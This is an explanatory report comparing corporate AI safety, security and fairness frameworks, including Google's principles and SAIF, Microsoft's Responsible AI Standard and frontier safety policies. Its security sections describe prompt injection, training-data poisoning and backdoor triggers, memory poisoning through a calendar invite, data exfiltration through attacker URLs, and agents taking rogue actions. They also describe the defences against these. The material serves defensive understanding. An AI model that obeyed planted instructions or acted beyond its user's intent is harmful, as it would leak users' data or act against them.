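# Corporate AI safety and security frameworks: what they commit to and how their coverage of safety, security and fairness compares

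## The four kinds of document and where they came from

Corporate AI safety and security frameworks are documents in which companies that develop artificial intelligence set out how they will build, test, protect and release it. Most began as voluntary, though laws in California and the European Union now cover part of their content. Companies use the word "framework" loosely, for anything from a page of values to a manual for engineers, advice on keeping attackers out, or a plan for what to do once a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Almost all of these documents are one of four kinds: AI principles, product standards, security frameworks and frontier safety frameworks.

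### One example of each kind

AI principles are a company's short public statement of the values its AI should respect. Google and Microsoft both published theirs in 2018. Microsoft has six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft's web page *Principles and approach* gives each principle one sentence and one question. For fairness, the sentence is "AI systems should treat all people fairly", and the question is how a system might allocate opportunities, resources and information fairly. An engineer could not tell from these what to measure, or how large a gap between two groups is too large. Google's first version also listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google dropped that list when it rewrote its principles in February 2025.

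A product standard turns such values into work for product teams. The main example is Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for AI products. Microsoft published the text of the 2022 version. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a redesigned Standard, with core requirements and additional ones for particular scenarios. These requirements apply to models, platform services and finished applications. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. It also carried out more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses, which need extra central review because they could cause significant harm.

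One of Microsoft's own case studies describes a team's work on Browse with Copilot, a feature that lets the company's AI assistant carry out tasks on websites. The team first mapped the risks, including prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material a model reads so that it acts against its user or operator. It then staged realistic attacks, added several layers of safeguards (measures that lower the chance of harm or misuse), and released the feature as a preview with controls for the user.

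Security frameworks have the narrower purpose of protecting AI systems from attack. Google launched its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023. According to Google's *Why SAIF?*, it is a public version of the framework the company uses internally. It covers model theft, tampering with training data, prompt injection, and leaks of sensitive information from training data. In October 2025 Google released SAIF 2.0, which extended the framework to agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to take actions over several steps, such as sending email or running code. Unusually, Google offers SAIF to any organisation that makes AI models, products or features, with an overview of risks for executives and technical guidance for specialists. Google leaves fairness and safety to its other practices, so a firm could follow SAIF fully and still sell a system that discriminates.

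A frontier safety framework sets out how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and respond to the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in the current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic plans to use filters that block dangerous requests, test those filters continually, and tighten security.

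The scope of these frameworks is deliberately narrow. Anthropic confines its policy to catastrophic risk, meaning harms on the order of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and handles other concerns through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise covers only severe risks from highly capable models, and practices under the AI Principles cover the rest. Neither document sets rules for problems such as a chatbot giving a teenager bad advice.

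### From ethics guidelines to signed commitments

The principles of 2018 were among many such documents published around that time. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) surveyed 84 of them, from companies, governments and other bodies. No principle appeared in all 84, but more than half shared five themes: transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. Even where they shared a theme, the documents differed on what it meant and how to put it into practice.

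Four years later, governments began to ask individual companies for commitments. In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups the eight commitments under safety, security and trust, and scores how well the companies kept them.

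Two of the pledges concern safety. The companies would have insiders and outsiders probe their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and would share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. Two concern security. The companies would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model, and would reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The remaining four concern public trust and cover marking AI-generated content, reporting what models can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The seventh pledge includes harmful bias and discrimination as a subject for research, but under it the companies commit to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children.

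The July text applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September, as Wang and colleagues note, the White House changed the threshold to the most advanced model that each company had itself produced. A company trailing the leaders might never have exceeded the July threshold, but its next flagship model would exceed the September one. The White House did not set up any way to check whether companies kept their promises in either round.

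Frontier safety frameworks developed alongside these pledges. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the concept in 2023, the year of Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024.

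Days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four others, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, joined afterwards. Each of the twenty agreed to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe AI risks, which only three developers had done before. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from early 2025, lists twelve of the twenty as having published a framework and six as having published none. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) traces its origin to the Seoul commitments.

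The subject of the promises shifted over these six years. Fairness was among the most common themes in the 2019 guidelines, and the White House pledges still included it as a research topic. The frameworks promised in Seoul concern severe risks, and a company can publish one without addressing how its products treat different groups of people.

### Safety, security, fairness and accountability

Safety is freedom from harm caused by an AI system's behaviour or use. Everyday safety is about ordinary products that fail or hurt their users. Safety from severe harm is about rare events on a very large scale, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. Microsoft's principle of "reliability and safety" is mostly about everyday safety, while the frontier frameworks are about severe harm.

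Security is the protection of an AI system, its data and its model against attackers. If a pharmacy's chatbot confuses two medicines and tells a customer to take the wrong dose, that is a safety failure, because nobody attacked it. If a stranger hides instructions in a web page that the chatbot reads, and the chatbot sends the customer's prescriptions to the stranger, that is a security failure. Better testing on questions about medicines might prevent the first failure but would do little about the second, which calls for a barrier that stops the chatbot from obeying instructions in text it should only read.

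Safety and security overlap because a thief who copies the weights of a dangerous model can run it without the developer's safeguards. Frontier safety frameworks therefore also contain rules on security. Microsoft calls securing frontier models "the first priority" of its framework.

AI-assisted cyberattacks are confusing to classify because the victim has a security problem, but from the developer's side the harm comes from how its model was used. The frontier frameworks therefore treat them as a severe risk alongside biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" abilities of this kind in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The concern was that users might break into other systems with Astra, which had not itself been breached.

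Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system serves, selects or depicts groups of people. A good average can hide unfairness. For example, a speech-to-text tool might get 97 percent of words right for nine-tenths of its users but only 70 percent for the remaining tenth, who speak with a different accent. Its overall accuracy would be about 94 percent, which may look acceptable on a test report. One user in ten would still have a much worse product, even though no attacker is involved and perhaps nobody is physically harmed.

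Accountability means that named people must decide, record and answer for what a system does. Suppose two companies release this speech tool. At the first, a manager saw the figures for each accent, approved the tool for informal notes but not for court records, and wrote down why. At the second, nobody looked at the figures and nobody can say who approved the release. The tool is equally unfair at both companies, but only the first has someone a user can complain to.

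### The main documents in December 2026

| Company | Document | Kind | Latest version | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI Principles | AI principles | February 2025 | The public |
| Google | Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | Security framework | Launched June 2023; SAIF 2.0, October 2025 | Customers and any other organisation building AI |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Frontier safety framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Own staff and the public |
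| Microsoft | AI principles | AI principles | 2018 | The public |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Standard | Product standard | Published text 2022; redesign described in 2026 | Own staff |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier safety framework | February 2026 | Own staff and the public |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Frontier safety framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Own staff and the public |
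| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier safety framework, written for legal requirements | 28 May 2026 | The public and regulators |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier safety framework | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Own staff and the public |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Frontier safety framework | First edition, February 2025 | The public |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Frontier safety framework | First edition, February 2025 | The public |
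| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Frontier safety framework | 20 August 2025 (draft February 2025) | The public |

OpenAI has two entries because it keeps its own method separate from its compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) says the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The older *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) "remains the foundation", and it was the one OpenAI applied to Astra in August. Anthropic also keeps its compliance documents separate from its policy.

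Some of these documents change quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Google has issued four editions of its framework in 23 months. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that the company was assessing a model under the framework in October.

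Even a small revision can change what a company has promised. In May 2025 Anthropic made what it called a minor change to a footnote about the security standard it requires once a model crosses certain thresholds. The footnote had previously exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, the standard no longer had to stop any sophisticated insider.

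## Principle, requirement or advice: how far each document binds the company

Anthropic had to edit that footnote because its rule was exact. If the company had promised only to take security seriously, it could have narrowed its protection without changing a word. Five questions help to separate a commitment from a statement of values:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. What triggers the duty?
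4. What evidence shows that they did it?
5. Who may change the text?

Suppose a company that sells a speech-to-text tool writes that its products should work for everyone. That sentence gives no employee a task. Suppose it instead writes that the head of each speech product must measure the error rate for every major accent before each release and file the figures with a reviewer, and that only the board may change this rule. An auditor could then quickly check whether the company had complied. The rule might still be poor, because the product head could file terrible figures and release the tool anyway. The questions show only how tightly a text binds a company, and a tightly binding rule may require very little.

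| Text | Who must act | What they must do | Trigger | Evidence | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles, 2018 list | Google as a whole | Refuse four kinds of application | A project of one of those kinds | None specified | Google |
| Google's AI Principles, 2025 | Google as a whole | Weigh benefits against risks and use "appropriate" oversight | Any AI development or deployment | None specified | Google |
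| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, 2022 | Product teams and their reviewers | Complete numbered steps | A stage of development, a new use or a yearly review | Internal records and some published documents | Microsoft |
| Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | Any organisation that adopts it | Consider recommended controls | The decision to adopt it | The adopter's own assessments and audits | Google |

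### Google's AI Principles

Google wrote its principles during a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it had developed AI that analysed drone footage. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the partnership in April 2018, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract and published its principles days later, on 7 June.

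Google called its seven principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Most of them read as aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. The firmer part was a list of four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
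- surveillance that breaks international norms
- technologies meant for ends that conflict with international law or human rights

Even this list left a lot to judgement. Google would go ahead with a risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the harm. The ban on weapons depended on a product's "principal purpose", so software that sorts drone footage might have passed even if an officer later used the results to choose a target. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how the company would be accountable for following the principles. Still, an engineer asked to build a missile guidance system could have cited a sentence that forbade it.

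Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) cites an Internet Archive copy showing that it was still online on 30 January. Google's *AI Principles* now have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google kept the weighing of benefits against risks almost unchanged. It replaced the bar on projects that violate international law with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with that law, and dropped the entries on weapons and surveillance without replacing them.

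Google gave several reasons for the change in *Responsible AI*, the post that announced it. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published frameworks that could serve as a common baseline. Countries were competing for leadership in AI, and Google thought that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security".

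The point about general-purpose technology has some force, because a company that sells one model for thousands of uses cannot easily name the model's principal purpose. The argument from common baselines is weaker. Google says it bases its yearly progress report on the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, but that framework explains how to manage risks and does not prohibit any application. National security might explain why Google dropped the ban on weapons, but it is a weaker explanation for the change on surveillance, since Google had only ruled out surveillance that violated international norms.

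Critics objected to both the new wording and the removal of the bans. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the reference to human rights "almost meaningless" in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025). EPIC, a US privacy group, complained of "vague language" in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Human Rights Watch, quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, described the shift from refusing weapons work to supporting national security as "stark". In *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), Amnesty International asked Google to restore its commitment and called on states to pass binding rules, because it considered self-regulation by technology companies a "facade".

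In April 2026 Google announced a contract with the Pentagon for classified military AI. On 1 May the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on a BBC investigation, gives some of the contract's terms. The Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. That wording seems to allow both uses if somebody judges the oversight appropriate. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google appeared to have no right to control or veto what the Pentagon did.

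A Google spokesperson replied that the company reviews such contracts through a consistent process that includes compliance with its AI Principles. This claim is hard to dispute because the 2025 principles contain little that such a contract could clearly violate.

The 2018 list might not have stopped the deal either. Google could have argued that a general-purpose model is not a weapon. It also signed Project Nimbus, a contract with Israel, in 2021, while the list was in force. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Nimbus supplies AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers. But with the list, Google would have had to explain publicly how a contract with a clause on autonomous weapons was consistent with a ban on weapons.

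### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft's Standard binds its staff much more closely, at least on paper. The company launched the first version internally in autumn 2019 and published the second in June 2022. In its announcement, Microsoft said that laws lagged behind AI's risks and that its teams needed more specific guidance than high-level principles. The 2022 text divides each principle into goals and each goal into numbered requirements. It lists recommendations about useful tools separately.

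One accountability goal in Microsoft (2022) applies to every AI system. It requires the team to complete an Impact Assessment early in the work, describing the system's uses, the people it affects and its possible harms. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must update it at least once a year, whenever an intended use is added, and before each new release stage. If a team built a tool to summarise meetings and later wanted to sell it for rating employees, it would have to update the assessment.

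The Standard has affected what Microsoft sells. In 2022, the company announced that it was retiring Azure Face features that claimed to infer people's emotions, gender or age from their faces, as part of bringing the service into line with the Standard. Experts had told Microsoft that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are, and the Standard requires evidence that a system can do what the company offers it for. If that evidence is missing, a team must close the gap, discontinue the system, or withdraw the claimed use and tell customers.

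The Standard is less strict about products that miss their own targets. Teams set Responsible Release Criteria, which are targets a system should meet before release. For the goal on human oversight, a team that misses its criteria must consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". If the system is a Sensitive Use, the team must also consult the company's Office of Responsible AI. The requirement does not forbid release in the meantime. A team could find that users often fail to interrupt a system in time, write its plan, and still comply if it released the product, unless its reviewers objected.

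Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and guidance on subjects such as memory and agents in 2024 and 2025. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams then helped redesign the whole Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. The Deployer Chapter, the first of its kind in the Standard, covers third-party AI applications that Microsoft deploys. For these applications, according to the web edition of the report, staff assess the supplier's documentation, address the risks of the particular use, inform users, and watch for problems after launch.

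Microsoft tailors its core requirements for its own technology to models, platform services and applications, and adds scenario requirements for cases such as frontier models, agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Copilot Cowork, for example, is an application with agentic abilities that can send email and schedule meetings inside a company's Microsoft 365 system. Under this design, it would have to meet both the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents. Employees find the requirements that apply to a product by answering a few factual questions about it during the review process.

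This structure makes it clearer to teams when each duty applies. It also lets Microsoft revise one scenario without changing the core, which is useful when a new kind of product appears. The company plans regular updates, so anyone who later wanted to know which rules applied to a product on its release date would need a dated copy of the Standard.

It is unclear whether the public can get a copy of the new Standard. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it was sharing the Standard itself. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (September 2026) announced the Transparency Report and explained how the new Standard is organised, but did not announce a release of its text. Microsoft's principles page directs readers to "The Microsoft Responsible AI Standard" without naming an edition. For now, the 2022 text is the safer basis for judging individual requirements, although some of them may no longer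 apply.

Outsiders can check the parts of Microsoft's system that reach customers. In 2026, Microsoft published 20 cards describing the capabilities and limits of its applications and platform services. A user of Copilot Cowork can see whether it asks before sending an email they have not already authorised. Microsoft also holds certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Certification requires an outside audit, but the audit covers the company's management processes and does not prove that a given product is safe or fair.

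Most of the rest is not public. The 2022 text does not require Microsoft to publish its Impact Assessments, release criteria or plans for missed targets. Microsoft publishes the number of Sensitive Use reviews it carries out, but that number does not show how strict the reviews were.

### The Secure AI Framework

SAIF places no duty on Google. Google describes this public version of its internal framework as "guidance" and suggests that organisations adopting it complete a risk self-assessment, discuss the results with their technical teams, and regularly audit their own controls.

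If one of Google's own products lacked a control that SAIF recommends, critics could embarrass the company but could not point to a promise it had broken. They also cannot compare the public framework with the internal one, so they cannot tell whether Google holds its own engineers to a stricter or looser standard than it recommends to others.

Advice like this can still become binding if a contract requires it. For example, a hospital buying a chatbot could include a contract term that requires the supplier to apply particular SAIF controls. The contract would bind Google only if Google were the supplier.

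### Whether a public text can hold a company to its word

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that documents like Google's cannot secure ethical practice by themselves. Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, but medicine has supports that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe them a duty of care, while developers work for companies that also answer to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history with settled norms, and tested ways of turning principles into clinical decisions. A doctor who betrays a patient can lose their licence. Mittelstadt argued that without these supports, companies can all agree to "fairness" while meaning different things by it.

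Microsoft's Standard supplies some of the missing methods, but not the penalties. An engineer who skips an Impact Assessment is accountable to Microsoft but not to any professional body.

Defenders of published principles reply that a public text lets outsiders hold a company to it. Some evidence supports them. Within two days of Google's revision, several organisations had compared the old wording with the new and explained what was gone. Google's departing employees could quote its remaining promises on human oversight and human rights against it. The written record also helps when a company's leaders play down a change. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner's account of a failed attempt to stop the Pentagon deal from inside, reports that Google's head of AI, Demis Hassabis, insisted the principles "haven't changed". But Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) says that the company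 updated them the year before.

Exposure has not been enough to change Google's course, however. The list stayed off its website and the Pentagon contract went ahead. In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven after thousands of its staff protested, before it had published any AI principles. Their pressure seems to have influenced the company more than any document. A public text can help such pressure by showing people exactly what to object to, but staff, customers or, where a law applies, a regulator must still be able to impose consequences for a broken promise. The company can also rewrite the promise instead of breaking it, as some developers have done with pledges to pause.

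The defenders' case is stronger when the text is precise. Microsoft's 2022 Standard requires teams to tell customers about demographic groups for whom a system may perform below its target. If a call centre's staff were getting poor transcripts, it could look for that information in the product's documentation and, if it were missing, ask Microsoft whether the team had tested for their accents. In its 2025 principles, Google promises safeguards to "avoid unfair bias", which gives the call centre nothing specific to ask for.

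## Security: protecting AI systems from attack and theft

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is much more specific than the company's AI Principles. It began in 2023 as six broad elements. Google later added a map of particular risks with controls for each, and then an extension for agents.

### SAIF's six elements

When it introduced SAIF, Google recommended that organisations:

1. extend their existing security to AI systems, and build up expertise in AI
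2. watch for attacks on AI, for example by monitoring what goes into and comes out of a generative model
3. use AI to automate their defences, since attackers will probably use it to scale up their attacks
4. apply consistent controls across all their platforms and tools
5. keep testing their defences and adjust them after incidents, for example by fine-tuning a model to respond better to attacks
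6. assess each AI system's risks within the business process it serves, including where its data comes from

Most of this would be familiar to a security department that had never dealt with AI. The sixth element matters because the danger depends so much on how a model is used. An attacker who takes control of a model can do little damage if it only suggests meeting times, but could empty an account if it approves invoices.

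### The Risk Map

The Risk Map is more practical. It divides an AI system into four components: data, infrastructure (where a company stores, trains and runs its models), the model, and the application people use. Google's *SAIF Map* also distinguishes model creators, who train or fine-tune models, from model consumers, who build products on them. A hospital that builds a booking assistant on a rented model is a consumer, and it also becomes a creator if it trains that model further on its own records.

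Google's *Risks* describes 15 risks and names who can reduce each one. Google's *Controls* describes 24 controls.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Who can reduce it | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone alters training data to weaken or steer the model | Creators | Clean the data, restrict access, verify integrity |
| Unauthorised training data | A developer trains on data it has no right to use | Creators | Check permissions, clean the data |
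| Model source tampering | Someone changes the model's code, weights or supporting software | Creators | Restrict access, verify integrity, use secure tools |
| Excessive data handling | A company keeps or shares more user data than its policies allow | Creators | Handle user data as users agreed |
| Model exfiltration | Someone steals the model | Both | Restrict access, keep an inventory, use secure tools |
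| Model deployment tampering | Someone changes the software that runs the model | Both | Use secure tools |
| Denial of service | Costly or constant queries make the model unavailable | Consumers | Control access to the application |
| Model reverse engineering | Someone clones the model by studying its answers | Consumers | Control access to the application |
| Insecure integrated component | A flawed plugin or library lets attackers in | Consumers | Limit the permissions of agents and plugins |
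| Prompt injection | The model obeys commands planted in its input | Both | Filter inputs and outputs, train and test against attacks |
| Model evasion | A small change to an input causes a wrong result, such as a sticker on a stop sign | Both | Train and test against attacks |
| Sensitive data disclosure | The model reveals private data | Both | Limit personal data, filter outputs |
| Inferred sensitive data | The model works out private facts about someone | Both | Manage training data, filter outputs |
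| Insecure model output | An application passes on harmful output without checking it | Consumers | Filter outputs |
| Rogue actions | An agent does something its user did not intend | Consumers | Limit permissions, ask the user, filter outputs |

Sixteen of the controls address particular risks. The other eight cover testing and governance, such as staged attacks and incident response plans, and Google recommends them for every risk.

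The map can help buyers as well as engineers. Only creators can do much about data poisoning, because consumers never see the training data. The hospital with the booking assistant would have to ask how its supplier cleans that data, but it could at least learn from SAIF to ask this.

### Following data poisoning through the map

Attackers can poison training data before a developer collects it. Developers train large models on text and images from across the web, so an attacker can alter a public source and wait for them to download it. Google cites researchers who showed that they could do this to popular data sources at very little cost. An insider could also slip bad examples into a stored dataset, or into the smaller sets that developers use for fine-tuning.

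Some poisoning makes a model perform worse in general. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a login system that an attacker has trained to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, so that anyone with the picture can get in. Ordinary testing would probably miss the flaw because few testers would try such a picture.

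SAIF puts most of the defence early in development. The developer removes suspicious material before training, limits who can change the datasets, and checks that nobody has altered them. If a source later turns out to be bad, the developer can use an inventory of data and models to find which models it trained on that source.

Curry and Beanish write in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* that Google filters and cleans the training data for its own Gemini models, while customers who fine-tune a model are responsible for their own data. They suggest that customers use automated checks that raise an alert when the values in a dataset shift or many entries suddenly go missing. These checks should catch a clumsy attack, but a few carefully written examples might not change the statistics enough to trigger an alert. The developer would then have to notice the model's odd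 behaviour during evaluation or after release.

### Following prompt injection through the map

Prompt injection occurs while people are using the model. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* calls it an "inherent risk in AI models" because a single prompt contains both the model's instructions and the material it should only read, and the model can confuse the two.

Google uses the term broadly to include jailbreaks, in which users themselves write prompts to bypass a model's restrictions, although frontier safety frameworks treat these mainly as misuse. Attackers can also hide instructions in images that a model reads.

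In 2023 Google compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. It suggested adapting existing defences, such as cleaning and limiting the input. The comparison is useful but too optimistic, because programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Díaz, Kern and Olive acknowledge in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (2025) that language models have no equally reliable separation.

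SAIF recommends several partial defences. Filters check the input for attacks, training teaches the model to ignore planted instructions, and further filters check the output before it reaches a user or another program. An attack can still get past all of them, and the harm then depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only displays text might show a false summary, but one with access to the user's email could forward private messages to a stranger.

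### The extension to agents

Attacks on agents can do more harm than attacks on simple chatbots because agents act with their user's authority. Agents also read more untrusted text. An agent typically makes a plan, uses a tool, reads the result and revises the plan, and Díaz and colleagues point out that each round gives an attacker another chance to take over.

An agent with memory may also store a planted instruction as a fact and act on it during a later, unrelated task. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes a rule hidden in a calendar invitation that makes an agent open the front door when the user later says an unrelated word. The user would have little reason to connect the open door with the invitation.

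Google names two main risks for agents. The first is rogue actions, meaning anything harmful or unintended that an agent does, whether or not an attacker is involved. For example, a user might write "email Mike about the project update", and the agent might send confidential plans to the wrong Mike. That is more a safety failure than a security failure, so SAIF's extension covers slightly more than security.

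The second is disclosure of sensitive data. An attacker can get an agent to fetch private information and pass it on, for example by putting it in the address of a web page the attacker controls. An agent can also reveal information that is out of place, such as a person's health history when booking a restaurant.

Díaz and colleagues propose three principles in response:

- Human control: every agent has identified people in charge of it, and the system can tell their instructions from other text. It asks them before it does anything critical or irreversible, such as deleting large amounts of data.
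- Limited powers: an agent has only the permissions its task needs. A research agent should not be able to change financial accounts, and a general assistant should lose the power to delete files while it helps with a short story. Users can inspect and withdraw permissions, and the agent cannot extend them itself.
- Observability: the system records what the agent read, which tools it used, what it produced and, ideally, its reasoning. It also protects any private data in those records.

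SAIF has a control for each principle, but its control on user approval is stricter than the paper's. Google tells adopters to ensure approval for "any actions" that alter user data or that an agent takes on the user's behalf. Read literally, this would require an agent filing 200 emails to ask for approval 200 times, and most people would soon approve without reading. The paper's narrower rule seems more workable, but each organisation must decide which actions count as critical.

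### How Google enforces the limits

Google combines two layers of defence, one of which is a policy engine. This is ordinary software outside the model that checks each action before it happens. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user about purchases between $100 and $500. It applies the same rule no matter how persuasive the text that misled the model.

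Fixed rules, however, handle context poorly. Sending an email after reading a document is right if the user asked for a summary to go to a colleague, but it is a leak if the instruction came from the document. Google's other layer therefore uses AI models to look for signs of attack and to predict whether a plan will end badly. These models handle context better than fixed rules, but attackers can fool them.

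A planted instruction might tell a shopping agent to buy a $90 gift card and send the code to a stranger. The purchase is too small to trigger the spending rule in the example, so unless another rule covers gift cards or outgoing messages, only the AI layer could stop it. Díaz and colleagues accept that neither layer is enough alone. Google also uses staged attacks, repeat tests of old vulnerabilities, and reports from outside researchers to find weaknesses.

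The Risk Map lists only model consumers as able to reduce rogue actions. This seems too narrow, because Google's defences include training the model to resist attacks, which is the model creator's job. A small company that builds an agent on someone else's model can restrict the agent's permissions, but it usually cannot make the underlying model much harder to trick.

### The transfer to CoSAI

In 2024 Google helped launch the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body that develops open guidance and tools. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the founders. In September 2025 Google donated data from its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), including the Risk Map, to CoSAI, according to *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) by OASIS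 Open, the standards organisation that hosts CoSAI.

The coalition now maintains and expands its own edition of the map, so companies that compete with Google can help decide which risks it covers. CoSAI (2026) also lists new work on agent identity, published in April 2026, and on dividing responsibility for AI security, published in May. The May work is directly relevant to SAIF's split between creators and consumers.

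A shared map should make it easier for customers to compare suppliers, since suppliers can at least use the same names for the same risks. The map does not require members to adopt the controls.

### What SAIF leaves open

SAIF sets no minimum standard for a company to meet. One question in Google's *Risk Self Assessment* is whether an organisation tests its models against hostile inputs, and a company could answer yes whether it had tested for an afternoon or for three months. The assessment then lists relevant risks and controls that "may help". SAIF also sets no maximum rate of successful attacks for a product to go on sale.

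There is a reasonable case for SAIF not setting limits on failure rates, because it is for organisations of every size, and a rate that is tolerable in a film recommender would be alarming in a payment system. But Google could have asked adopters to set their own limits before testing and to record the results, as Microsoft's 2022 Standard does with its Responsible Release Criteria.

SAIF does not require an outside check either. Google describes its red-teaming control as "self-driven". Under its product governance control, organisations should validate products against "established" requirements, but Google does not specify who should establish them. An organisation could therefore write weak requirements, test its own product against them and report that it had followed SAIF.

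Fairness is outside SAIF's aims. The closest risk to it on SAIF's risk map is inferred sensitive data, such as a model working out someone's sexual orientation from the accounts they follow, which Google treats as a privacy problem. None of the 24 controls involves comparing how well a system works for different groups.

Google recommends limiting personal data in training and evaluation, which protects people if the data leaks. But a company that also removed age and ethnicity from its test data could no longer easily check whether the system made more mistakes for older people or an ethnic minority. An organisation that wants both privacy and fairness would have to keep some of this data under tight protection, and SAIF does not explain how to decide what to keep.

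### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft's 2022 Standard contains far less about security than SAIF does. Its security goal is one sentence that points to the company's separate Security Policy, whereas the fairness goal of providing similar quality of service to different groups has nine numbered requirements.

Microsoft already had a Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of practices for building secure software that it has required since 2004. The Standard's short security goal avoided duplicating those rules, but readers in 2022 could not learn from the Standard how Microsoft handled poisoned data or prompt injection.

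In February 2026 Microsoft described how it was extending the SDL to AI. It named six areas:

- threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack a system
- visibility into what an AI system is doing
- protection for what a system remembers
- identities and access rules for agents
- procedures for publishing models
- ways to shut a system down safely

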